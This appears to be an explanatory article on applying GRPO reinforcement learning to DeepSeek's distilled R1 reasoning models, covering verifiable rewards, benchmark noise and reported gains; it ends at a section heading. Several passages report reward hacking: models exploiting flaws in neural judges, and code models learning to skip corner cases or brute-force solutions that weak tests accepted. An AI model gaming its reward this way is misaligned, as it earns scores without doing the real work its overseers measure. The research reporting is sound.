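# Reinforcement learning applied to already-distilled small reasoning models

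## How the models are distilled, trained further and scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On a hard competition problem, the working can run to ten thousand tokens or more as the model tries an approach, checks a step, abandons the approach and starts another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six much smaller models it had trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. Other groups soon trained these small models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

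### Distillation from R1

Distillation here means training a small "student" model to reproduce text written by a stronger "teacher" model. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a training set of 804,745 examples. About 395,000 are mathematics, 211,000 are code, 20,000 are science and logic, and 178,000 are general tasks such as writing and translation. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones, discarding any that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read. The teacher for the reasoning examples was an intermediate version of R1, saved after its first stage of reinforcement learning, rather than the finished model. The average mathematics example is about 6,100 tokens long and the average code example about 7,400.

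The students learned from this text by supervised fine-tuning. At each position in an example, the student sees the problem and everything the teacher wrote up to that point, and training raises the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. In symbols, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the problem, y the teacher's response, and π_θ the probability that a model with weights θ gives to token y_t after the tokens before it. Nothing in this objective depends on whether the student, writing on its own, would reach the right answer. It rewards resemblance to the teacher and nothing else.

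DeepSeek trained each student on two to three passes through the data, with examples of up to 32,768 tokens. Four students started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Those with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. Those with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The other two students started from Meta's Llama models, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

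DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models. It expected that doing so could improve them substantially, but left that work to other researchers. Their later runs drew interest because DeepSeek had also reported that small models gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning. A large gain from reinforcement learning after distillation would mean that combining the two methods was worth studying, as well as comparing them.

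### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response. In mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program scores it 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training problems because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. For programming, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided training another neural network to judge the reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit the flaws of such judges in long training runs, getting high scores without doing better work.

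Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, trained the 7B and 14B students further at NVIDIA using a simple reward. A mathematical answer gets 1 if a symbolic algebra library finds it equivalent to the reference, and a program gets 1 if it passes every test within the time limit. Anything else gets 0, with no bonus for formatting and no penalty for length. Checking 1,024 mathematical answers took about 4 seconds, while checking 1,024 programs took more than 9 minutes, so the group trained on the two subjects separately.

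A plain rule for scoring answers can still make mistakes. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several published answer checkers before training the 7B and 32B students at the Chinese company Skywork AI. One checker dropped exponents, reading a² as a. Two others accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones than the rest. Flawed problems also added noise. One item in a public dataset read only "Which number is greater than 0.7", with the options missing. It had passed an earlier filter because the model had matched the reference answer at least once in 16 attempts, perhaps by guessing or because the question was in its training data.

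Such errors matter because the model trains on whatever the checker accepts. Chen and colleagues tested this on code by deliberately adding bad problems. Accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly midway through training when the test cases were so weak that wrong programs passed, and levelled off early when faulty tests rejected correct programs. They attribute the sudden drop to the model learning to ignore corner cases or write slow brute-force solutions, since both had earned full marks.

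### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Both groups used these scores to update their models with versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward of 1 should change the model more on a problem it usually fails than on one it nearly always solves. The training method therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the score to expect.

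The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets the baseline from a second neural network that predicts the final reward from a partial response. This network is typically about as large as the model itself and takes up memory and computing time. Long reasoning also makes the reward harder to predict, because the model may well contradict later what it wrote early on. GRPO needs no second network because its baseline is the average score of several attempts at the same problem.

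A training step starts with a batch of problems. For each problem, the current model writes a group of G complete responses, or rollouts, sampling tokens at random according to its own probabilities so that the rollouts differ. DeepSeek used groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1; Chen and colleagues used 8 or 16. These groups are large by the standards of other methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO values each rollout only relative to the others for the same problem, so a small group is a poor basis for comparison.

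The checker then scores every rollout, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and "std" is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose that the model writes 8 rollouts for a problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The two successes together pull exactly as hard as the six failures push, and the advantages sum to zero. Other outcomes with 8 rollouts look like this:

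| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A rare success earns a large advantage, and a rare failure a large penalty. (The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training objective, points out. If the standard deviation uses G − 1 in place of G, the values for 2 correct rollouts become +1.62 and −0.54.)

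When all 8 rollouts are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. He and colleagues had the 7B student attempt each of their mathematics problems 16 times before training. It solved 32.4% of them every time and 21.4% never, which left fewer than half usable. For the 32B student, only 37.3% were usable. They removed the rest in advance, and at the start of each later stage they also dropped the problems the model had come to solve every time.

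The last part of the step is the update itself. GRPO computes the following quantity for each token o_{i,t} (token number t of rollout i) and adjusts the weights θ to increase its average:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

GRPO averages first over the tokens in each rollout, then over the G rollouts in the group, and finally over the problems in the batch. The ratio ρ is the probability the updated model assigns to a token, divided by the probability the model assigned to it when it generated the rollout. The ratio starts at 1. The objective increases with ρ when the advantage is positive and decreases with ρ when the advantage is negative.

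Because a single batch of rollouts is noisy, clipping limits how far the model can move in response to it. With ε at 0.2, the value He and colleagues chose, a token that had probability 0.30 is pushed up no further once it reaches 0.36 if the rollout was correct, and down no further once it reaches 0.24 if the rollout was wrong. The choice of ε varies widely. In the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek set it at 10, so a token could become eleven times as probable before the clip took effect.

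The final term, D, is the KL penalty, which holds the model near a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training began. For each token GRPO computes

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

from the probabilities that the two models give to it. The result is 0 when they agree and grows as they move apart in either direction. The coefficient β sets its strength: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 for R1. He and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both set β to 0 and so removed the penalty altogether, the former after finding that it dragged the model back towards the reference and held up later gains.

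GRPO assigns credit crudely, giving every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the model takes a useless 3,000-token detour, corrects itself, and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the detour along with the correction. Training can separate useful steps from useless ones only by comparing many rollouts across many problems, which assumes that useful steps appear more often in successful rollouts.

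Averaging within each rollout first gives every rollout the same total weight, whatever its length. Each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer therefore receives a fifth of the penalty of a token in a 2,000-token wrong answer. To avoid this, both Skywork and NVIDIA averaged over all tokens in the batch, which gives each token equal weight.

### On-policy and off-policy updates

Generating rollouts takes far longer than updating the weights. In a run that He and colleagues timed, generation took 77.6% of the training time and weight updates took 6.9%. This is a reason to make more than one update from each batch.

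In reinforcement learning, the model that chooses the tokens is called the "policy". An update is on-policy if the rollouts come from the current model, and off-policy if they come from a slightly older version. Suppose a batch has 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts. If the trainer uses the whole batch for one update and then generates a fresh batch, every update is on-policy. If the trainer splits the batch into four parts and makes an update after each, only the first update is on-policy, because the weights have changed before the second. Going through the same batch twice also makes the later updates off-policy. He et al. give a formula in which the number of updates per batch equals the number of parts times the number of passes, and training is on-policy only when that number is 1.

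*DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch. For R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 parts for separate updates, so most of its updates were off-policy. Chen and colleagues made only one update per batch, and so did He and colleagues for two of their three released models, because extra updates made entropy (the spread of the model's token probabilities) collapse early.

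On-policy training also makes the mathematics much simpler. The ratio ρ is exactly 1 at the moment of the update, so the clip has nothing to do. With the KL penalty gone as well, Chen and colleagues note, GRPO reduces to a classic method called REINFORCE, in which each update follows

$$A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

averaged over all tokens, where q is the problem. Apart from the factor A_i, this is the same expression that drives supervised fine-tuning. In distillation the text comes from the teacher and every token counts as a good example. In on-policy reinforcement learning the text comes from the student itself, and the advantage decides whether to imitate it or steer away from it, and how strongly. So the student can learn from its own mistakes, which never appear in the teacher's text, but it can only reinforce solutions that it already manages to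 produce at least occasionally.

### Benchmarks and averaging

Most of the published results rest on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong US high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets two versions a year, and its *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II* describes each as 15 questions in three hours, where every answer is an integer from 000 to 999. Together the two versions make a benchmark of 30 problems that a program can mark unambiguously. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. It has become too easy to be of much use here, because the four Qwen students already scored between 83.9% and 94.3% on it before any reinforcement learning, compared with 28.9% to 72.6% on AIME 2024.

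For programming, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces as they appear. Each problem is dated, so evaluators can test a model only on problems released after its training data ended. The sixth release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on distilling language agents. Researchers usually test on a recent subset. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use "v5" for problems from August 2024 to February 2025 and "v6" for those from the next three months, so a "v6" score may not cover the whole sixth release.

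AIME 2025 is a cleaner test of the distilled students than AIME 2024 because it took place after their release. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with its test problems, but concedes that this does not catch paraphrases.

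Scores on a 30-problem benchmark are also noisy. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and a reasoning model that samples its tokens at random will often solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment that evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. On small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, the standard deviation between runs of the same model ranged from 5 to 15 points, so a gain of that size from a single run could be due to chance.

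To reduce the effect of random sampling, evaluators usually sample k responses to each problem and report the average share that are correct, a measure called avg@k. It estimates pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. (Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct.) Always picking the likeliest token would remove the randomness, but DeepSeek found that its reasoning models then repeat themselves more and that results vary a lot from one saved version of a model to the next. DeepSeek used 64 responses per problem for AIME, 16 for MATH-500 and 8 for LiveCodeBench. On AIME 2024, Chen and colleagues put the standard error at 1.8 points with 16 responses per problem, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems, since the model might have scored higher or lower on a different 30.

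Even averaged scores are not quite comparable between groups. Chen et al. followed DeepSeek's settings, sampling 64 responses per AIME problem at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. He et al. sampled 32 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Both allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. A difference of a point or two between the two groups' models is too small to rank them.

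## Accuracy before and after reinforcement learning in the released models

In 2025, several groups trained DeepSeek's distilled models further with reinforcement learning, released the results, and compared their benchmark scores with those of the starting models. The four projects with the fullest accounts are DeepScaleR and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which started from the 1.5B distilled model, and Skywork-OR1 and AceReason-Nemotron, which started from distilled models of 7B to 32B.

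### The 1.5B student

For *DeepScaleR* (2025), Luo, Tan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained the smallest student on mathematics alone. They gathered about 40,000 competition problems: AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, earlier problems from the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and the existing collections Omni-MATH and Still. They used a language model to extract answers from published solutions, removed duplicates, and dropped problems whose answers a symbolic algebra library could not grade.

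Training took 3,800 GPU hours (hours on a single graphics processor) on NVIDIA A100 chips and cost about $4,500. Luo and colleagues estimate that copying R1's training schedule with a model this small would have taken at least 70,000 GPU hours. They credit the saving to starting from a distilled model and raising the response-length limit in steps.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, or about four more problems out of 30, which put the model slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview at 40.0%. *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, Agentica's page for the released model, also gives results for four other benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on AMC 2023, 6.7 on OlympiadBench, 5.0 on MATH-500 and 3.7 on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems. The two largest gains were on AIME and AMC, and earlier years of both contests supplied training problems.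 The model may have adapted partly to the style of those contests, although MATH-500 also had less room to rise.

The AIME gain is too large to be explained by sampling luck. With 16 responses per problem, Chen and colleagues estimate a standard error of 1.8 points, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gain is more than five times that. It also seems repeatable. NVIDIA followed the DeepScaleR recipe in its own training software, NeMo-RL, with the same student and the same problems, and its model also passed 40% on AIME 2024. Few results in this literature have been repeated by a second organisation.

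In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA then trained the same student for much longer and on a wider range of problems. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours on H100 chips, which are faster than A100s, or roughly three weeks on their 32 GPUs. The 136,000 training problems were of five kinds, and the mathematics problems were the DeepScaleR set.

| Kind of task | Training problems | Reward | Average gain (points) |
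|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | right or wrong | 14.7 |
| Code | 24,000 | share of tests passed | 13.9 |
| Science | 25,000 | right or wrong | 25.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | partial credit | 54.8 |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | partial credit | 18.1 |

(These are the figures in the paper's summary. Its results section puts mathematics at 15.7, science at 25.9 and instruction following at 22.0.)

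Liu and colleagues trained the model in eight successive runs, making changes in response to problems in the previous run. They ended run 1 when their monitored scores became unstable, then reset the reference model for the KL penalty and kept the same settings for run 2. They added instruction following in run 3 and stopped when the model began repeating its answers without ending the response. In runs 4 and 5 they penalised responses that did not end properly. In runs 6 and 7 they doubled the rollouts per problem from 16 to 32, and in run 8 they went back to 16 and doubled the response-length limit to about 16,000 tokens. Because so many things changed between runs, the final scores cannot show which changes mattered.

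A large part of the 54.8-point average gain on logic puzzles comes from learning the answer format. Answers must appear between a particular pair of tags, but the distilled student kept putting them in a box, as it had learned to do for mathematics, and so failed even simple arithmetic and algebra tasks. After reinforcement learning it scored highly on these tasks, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the format was easy to learn. The model often made little progress on harder categories, such as games and puzzles about code.

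Liu and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to end or reset a run. It included AIME 2024, Codeforces problems, the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, all of which are also among their final benchmarks. The model did not train on them, but the researchers could see which training decisions improved its results on them. AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench were not in the validation set, so they are better tests of this model.

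### The 7B, 14B and 32B students

He and colleagues at Skywork collected about 105,000 mathematics problems and 13,700 programming problems. For each student, they removed the problems it always or never solved. This left a little under 50,000 mathematics and about 6,600 programming problems for the 7B student, and a little under 40,000 and about 5,200 for the 32B. They trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B on mathematics alone and Skywork-OR1-7B and Skywork-OR1-32B on both subjects, and released all three models.

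He and colleagues report that average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench rose from 43.6% to 57.5% for the 7B model and from 57.8% to 72.8% for the 32B, gains of 13.9 and 15.0 points. The final averages match their detailed results, but the starting averages do not. The 7B student's listed scores are 55.5%, 39.2% and 37.6%, which average 44.1%. The 32B student's are 72.9%, 59.0% and 57.2%, which average 63.0%. Skywork lists the same starting scores on the page for an earlier preview of the models. By these scores, the gains are 13.4 points for the 7B model and 9.8 for the 32B, so the reported gain for the 32B is about 5 points too high.

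For its experiments on training settings, the same group also trained the 7B student for 2,700 steps under a simpler configuration, on 32 H800 chips. That model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, an average of 57.7%, compared with 57.5% for the released model. This is close to a second run, and the similar averages despite different settings make it less likely that the released model's result was due to luck. The timings He and colleagues give for this configuration imply that the run took about 10,000 GPU hours.

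Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B and 14B on about 49,000 mathematics problems and 8,520 programming problems. On AIME 2025, the 7B model rose from 39.0% to 53.6% and the 14B from 50.2% to 67.4%. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, the 7B model gained 7.6 points and the 14B gained 14.7. Both gained about 11 points on Brown University's 2025 olympiad. After training, the 14B model also outscored DeepSeek's distilled 32B and 70B models, which learned from the same teacher, on both AIME papers and on LiveCodeBench v5.

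| Model | Training problems | Reported compute | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 40,000 mathematics | 3,800 A100 hours | 28.8 → 43.1 | – | – |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 136,000 of five kinds | 16,000 H100 hours | mathematics average +14.7 | in that average | code average +13.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | mathematics only, from 105,000 before filtering | – | 55.5 → 69.8 | 39.2 → 52.3 | 37.6 → 43.6 |
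| Skywork-OR1-7B | from 105,000 mathematics and 13,700 code before filtering | – | 55.5 → 70.2 | 39.2 → 54.6 | 37.6 → 47.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 49,000 mathematics, 8,520 code | 128 H100s, hours not given | 55.5 → 69.0 | 39.0 → 53.6 | 37.6 → 51.8 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 49,000 mathematics, 8,520 code | 128 H100s, hours not given | 69.7 → 78.6 | 50.2 → 67.4 | 53.1 → 61.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | from 105,000 mathematics and 13,700 code before filtering | 309 hours per 1,000 steps, GPUs not given | 72.9 → 82.2 | 59.0 → 73.3 | 57.2 → 63.0 |

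Some of the starting scores come from DeepSeek rather than the group that did the training. Chen and colleagues took the students' scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench v5 from DeepSeek, and measured AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v6 themselves. Skywork's starting scores for the 7B student on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench are identical to DeepSeek's. Different test settings can shift a score by several points. For example, the distilled 32B student gets 59.0% on AIME 2025 in Skywork's results and 54.9% in NVIDIA's. The most reliable gains in the table are therefore AceReason's on AIME 2025, because one group measured the scores before and after training under the same settings, with 64 responses per problem.

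### Mathematics first, then code

Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics and code separately because programs take longer to check. They began with mathematics, raising the response-length limit from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, then trained on code at 24,000 to 32,000, and returned to mathematics at 32,000. They found this slightly more efficient than finishing all the mathematics first. Their scores after each of the first two stages show what each contributed.

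| Student and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, distilled only | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| 7B, after mathematics | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 37.6 |
| 7B, after code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 44.1 |
| 14B, distilled only | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 47.9 |
| 14B, after mathematics | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 50.9 |
| 14B, after code | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 54.9 |

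The code stage changed mathematics accuracy by a point or less in either direction, but the mathematics stage improved programming. Chen and colleagues report gains on LiveCodeBench v5 of 6.8 points for the 7B model and 5.8 for the 14B. (The table gives 5.5 for the 14B because that figure comes from an earlier point in training.) When they trained the distilled student on code without the mathematics stage first, the final LiveCodeBench score was considerably lower.

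They also sorted the LiveCodeBench problems by topic. Mathematics training helped on every topic, especially those closest to mathematics, such as counting and combinatorics. Code training added more on topics that depend on careful implementation, such as simulation, strings and graphs. Some of the transfer is unsurprising, because many contest programming problems are mathematics problems whose answer is a program. The gains on other topics suggest that the model also learned something more general, perhaps to check its work or finish its reasoning.

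The size of the transfer is uncertain, but 3 points is a safer estimate than 6. On v6, Chen and colleagues measured both the student and the trained model, and mathematics training added only 3.5 points at 7B and 3.0 at 14B. The larger gains on v5 rely on starting scores from DeepSeek. The two versions contain different problems, and v6 covers only three months of contests, so the difference in gains may be partly chance.

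Results from two other models show that gains in mathematics do not guarantee gains in code, even from the same starting model. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, trained on mathematics alone, gained 6.0 points on LiveCodeBench v5. AReaL-boba-RL-7B, which Ant Research trained on mathematics from the same student, gained about 9 points on AIME 2025, but Chen and colleagues measured it at 34.3% on LiveCodeBench v5, 3.3 points below the student's published score.

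Results are also mixed outside the R1 students. *Can One Domain Help Others* (2025) compared training on mathematics, code and puzzles, and found that mathematics training often lowered programming scores. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a 1.7B model to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics improved its selection for code, but training on code did little for its selection in mathematics. The results may disagree because R1's students had already imitated 211,000 worked programming examples. They could write programs in R1's style before reinforcement learning began, so better general reasoning could improve those programs.

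That history also weakens Chen and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which NVIDIA fine-tuned only on written mathematical solutions, scores 76.3% on AIME 2024 but only 19.3% on LiveCodeBench v5. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning in one subject damages performance in others, while reinforcement learning does not. But AceReason-Nemotron-14B started from a distilled model whose distillation data had included code, while OpenMath-Nemotron's fine-tuning data did not. A fair test would fine-tune the same R1-distilled model on mathematics alone and measure how much programming ability it lost.

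*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a later NVIDIA project, still trains on mathematics before code, because the mathematics stage makes later training more stable. Its code stage added between 2.4 and 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench v6 to models that already scored above 67%.

### Errors in the code rewards

A test suite can pass a faulty program (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). Chen and colleagues introduced both kinds of error on purpose, and both harmed code training. To create false negatives, they added problems whose official solution failed its own tests, or whose tests they could not confirm. They suspect that progress stalled because the model stopped using correct algorithms that the checker had marked wrong, and so lacked them for related problems later.

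To introduce false positives, they added unfiltered problems from public training sets whose tests missed tricky cases, and accuracy collapsed. One source was the training set of DeepCoder, another attempt to improve the R1 students at programming. Some wrong solutions passed every test DeepCoder had selected but failed the official tests.

He et al. ran the official solution to every programming problem through the problem's tests and kept the problem only if the solution passed them all. This catches tests that reject the official solution, but not tests that accept wrong programs. Their checker also could not handle problems with several valid outputs. For their training set they therefore kept only problems with thorough tests and a single correct output for each input, which excluded interactive problems and any that needed a special program to judge the answer.

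It is unclear how much harm weak tests do in practice. DeepCoder's models improved despite the tests that Chen and colleagues criticise. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* reports that accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 rose from 16.9% to 25.1% for the 1.5B student, and from 53.0% to 57.9% for the 14B with responses of up to 32,000 tokens. The collapse at NVIDIA came from mixing whole batches of unfiltered problems into the training set, so factors other than the false positives may have contributed.

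*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming problems in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks checked accepted at least one wrong solution. A wrong program that passes a weak test suite will pass it on every rollout, so the model earns the same undeserved reward each time, and the errors do not average out as random noise would.

A more controlled experiment suggests that fixing the tests may change little. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) studies models that repair software, where about a quarter of the repairs that passed the tests were wrong. The researchers trained one copy of a 9B model with GRPO on 512 cleaned-up tasks, and another copy on the same tasks with extra tests to catch wrong repairs. The copy with stricter tests earned a training reward 13 points lower. But when the researchers graded the first copy's repairs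 with the stricter tests, its reward fell by about as much. The two copies apparently made the same mistakes at about the same rate, and the stricter tests only exposed them. This was a base model working on a different kind of programming, so the result does not contradict the collapse at NVIDIA, but it suggests that weak tests are not always so destructive.

Errors in mathematical answers seem to do less harm. He and colleagues added hard problems they had previously excluded because the listed answer might not match the solution. Over the first 900 steps, the model initially learned slightly more slowly, then did about as well as it did without those problems. They infer that training can tolerate a small amount of error in the reference answers.

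### Choosing problems by the model's own success rate

GRPO learns only from problems with mixed results, meaning the model solves them in some attempts and fails in others. The same problem may therefore be useful to one student and too easy or too hard for another. For this reason, *Is it RL or Data* (2026) argues for grading difficulty by the trained model's own success rate, whereas an earlier method used a panel of stronger models. Of 100 problems chosen to span a range of difficulty, 73 gave mixed results in 8 attempts.

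The formula for advantages shows how the strength of the lesson varies with the success rate. If k rollouts out of G are correct, the advantages of the correct ones add up to

$$\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

and those of the wrong ones add up to the same amount with a minus sign. With 16 rollouts, the total is 8 when half are correct, 6.9 when 4 are correct and 3.9 when 15 are. Problems that the model already solves nearly every time thus take up as many rollouts as any others, but give weak lessons or none.

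Chen and colleagues measured this drawback. Before the stage with a 24,000-token limit, they had the 7B model attempt each of their 49,000 mathematics problems 16 times. They then trained copies of the model on the full set and on three nested subsets of it.

| Training problems | Number | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this stage | – | 62.2 | 50.2 |
| All | 49,000 | 63.3 | 51.1 |
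| Solved at most 14 times in 16 | 10,000 | 64.4 | 50.8 |
| Solved at most 10 times | 4,600 | 65.3 | 51.9 |
| Solved at most 6 times | 2,200 | 65.9 | 52.5 |

By this point in training, the model was solving about four-fifths of the problems at least 15 times out of 16. Dropping those problems, and then most of the rest, improved accuracy. Training on the 2,200 hardest problems gave scores 2.6 points higher on AIME 2024 and 1.4 points higher on AIME 2025 than training on the full set. The standard error on each difference is about 1 point, so the AIME 2024 gain is fairly convincing, but the AIME 2025 gain could easily be chance. AIME 2024 scores also rose steadily as the set shrank, which is stronger evidence than either comparison alone.

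The formula is symmetrical, so a problem with 2 successes in 16 attempts gives as strong a training signal as one with 14. It therefore doesn't explain why the harder problems are more useful. A likely reason is that success rates rise during training. A problem with 14 successes soon reaches 16 and stops contributing, while a problem with 2 moves towards the middle of the range, where the signal is strongest. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) also finds that most of GRPO's benefit comes from problems with low success rates.

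However, problems can be too hard to be useful for training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained three models, none of them distilled from R1, on subsets of different difficulty. Training on medium-difficulty problems gave average scores 0.4 to 1.0 points higher than training on the full set. Training on the hardest subset gave lower scores than the full set, by 1.1 points for one model and 11.2 for another. These results are compatible with NVIDIA's because the two experiments define "hard" differently. NVIDIA's hard set includes problems that the model solves up to 6 times in 16 and excludes any that R1 could not solve in eight attempts. The hardest subset in the other experiment contained many problems that the model never solved, and a model learns little from these.

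A training set can become less useful as models improve, because more of its problems are easy for a stronger model. DeepScaleR's 40,000 problems had worked well for the 1.5B student, in the Berkeley run and in the two at NVIDIA. He et al. then trained an early version of their 32B model on the same problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 improved slightly, then fell sharply after about 300 steps and returned to where it had started. Accuracy did not decline this way over about the same number of steps when they used their own collection, which added harder problems and went through stricter checks.

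Easy problems alone would explain a stall in accuracy better than a drop, since a problem that the model always solves doesn't change the model. He and colleagues attribute the drop to inconsistent filtering and quality control. The two explanations may be connected, because once a strong model solves most of the sound problems every time, faulty problems make up a larger share of those that still give mixed results and so have more influence on training. Nobody has tested this directly. The practical response was to keep measuring success rates during training, which He and colleagues did between stages. Chen and colleagues removed relatively easy programming problems after each pass through the data.

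### Limits of a before-and-after comparison

In these comparisons, the starting model and the trained model have the same architecture, size and distillation history, so a gain well beyond sampling error must come from something in the second stage. Three organisations, using different problems and software, found gains of roughly 13 to 17 points on AIME 2024 or 2025 for most of the models. DeepSeek correctly expected that reinforcement learning would improve its distilled models.

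The exact size of a gain is less certain. Almost every released model comes from a single long training run and was evaluated by the group that trained it. The group can also choose which saved version to release. Skywork trained its 32B model for 1,130 steps and released the version from step 1,000, which it marks on a chart of AIME scores. If a group picks the best of ten equally good versions using scores with a standard error of 1.2 points, luck alone will add nearly 2 points to the winner's score on average. That is too little to explain a gain of 14 points, but it could easily change which of two rival models scores higher.

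These comparisons also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of further training in general. The reinforcement learning stage gives a student thousands of extra GPU hours and tens of thousands of carefully chosen problems. None of the four projects gave a second copy of the same student more distillation on the same problems with similar computing power, so it is unknown how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

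*Residual Advantage* (2026) includes a small comparison of this kind, starting from the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher gives to each token. Average accuracy across MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 was 27.5% after two passes of distillation, 28.4% after distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and 25.7% after reinforcement learning alone. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points for the first and about 0.6 for the others. Replacing the second pass of distillation with reinforcement learning therefore raised the average by about 0.9 points. All of these models scored below 10% on both AIME exams, far lower than R1's students, so the difference could be much larger or smaller for those students.

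## Experiments on the response-length limit

The response-length limit is the largest number of tokens a rollout may have. When a rollout reaches the limit, the software stops it before the model has given a final answer, so the checker scores it 0. Most of the projects described above began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K) and raised it in stages. They did this mainly to save computing time, but the limit also changes how the models write. The groups disagree about whether a short first stage improves the final model or only reduces the computing time needed to train it.

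### Why long responses cost so much

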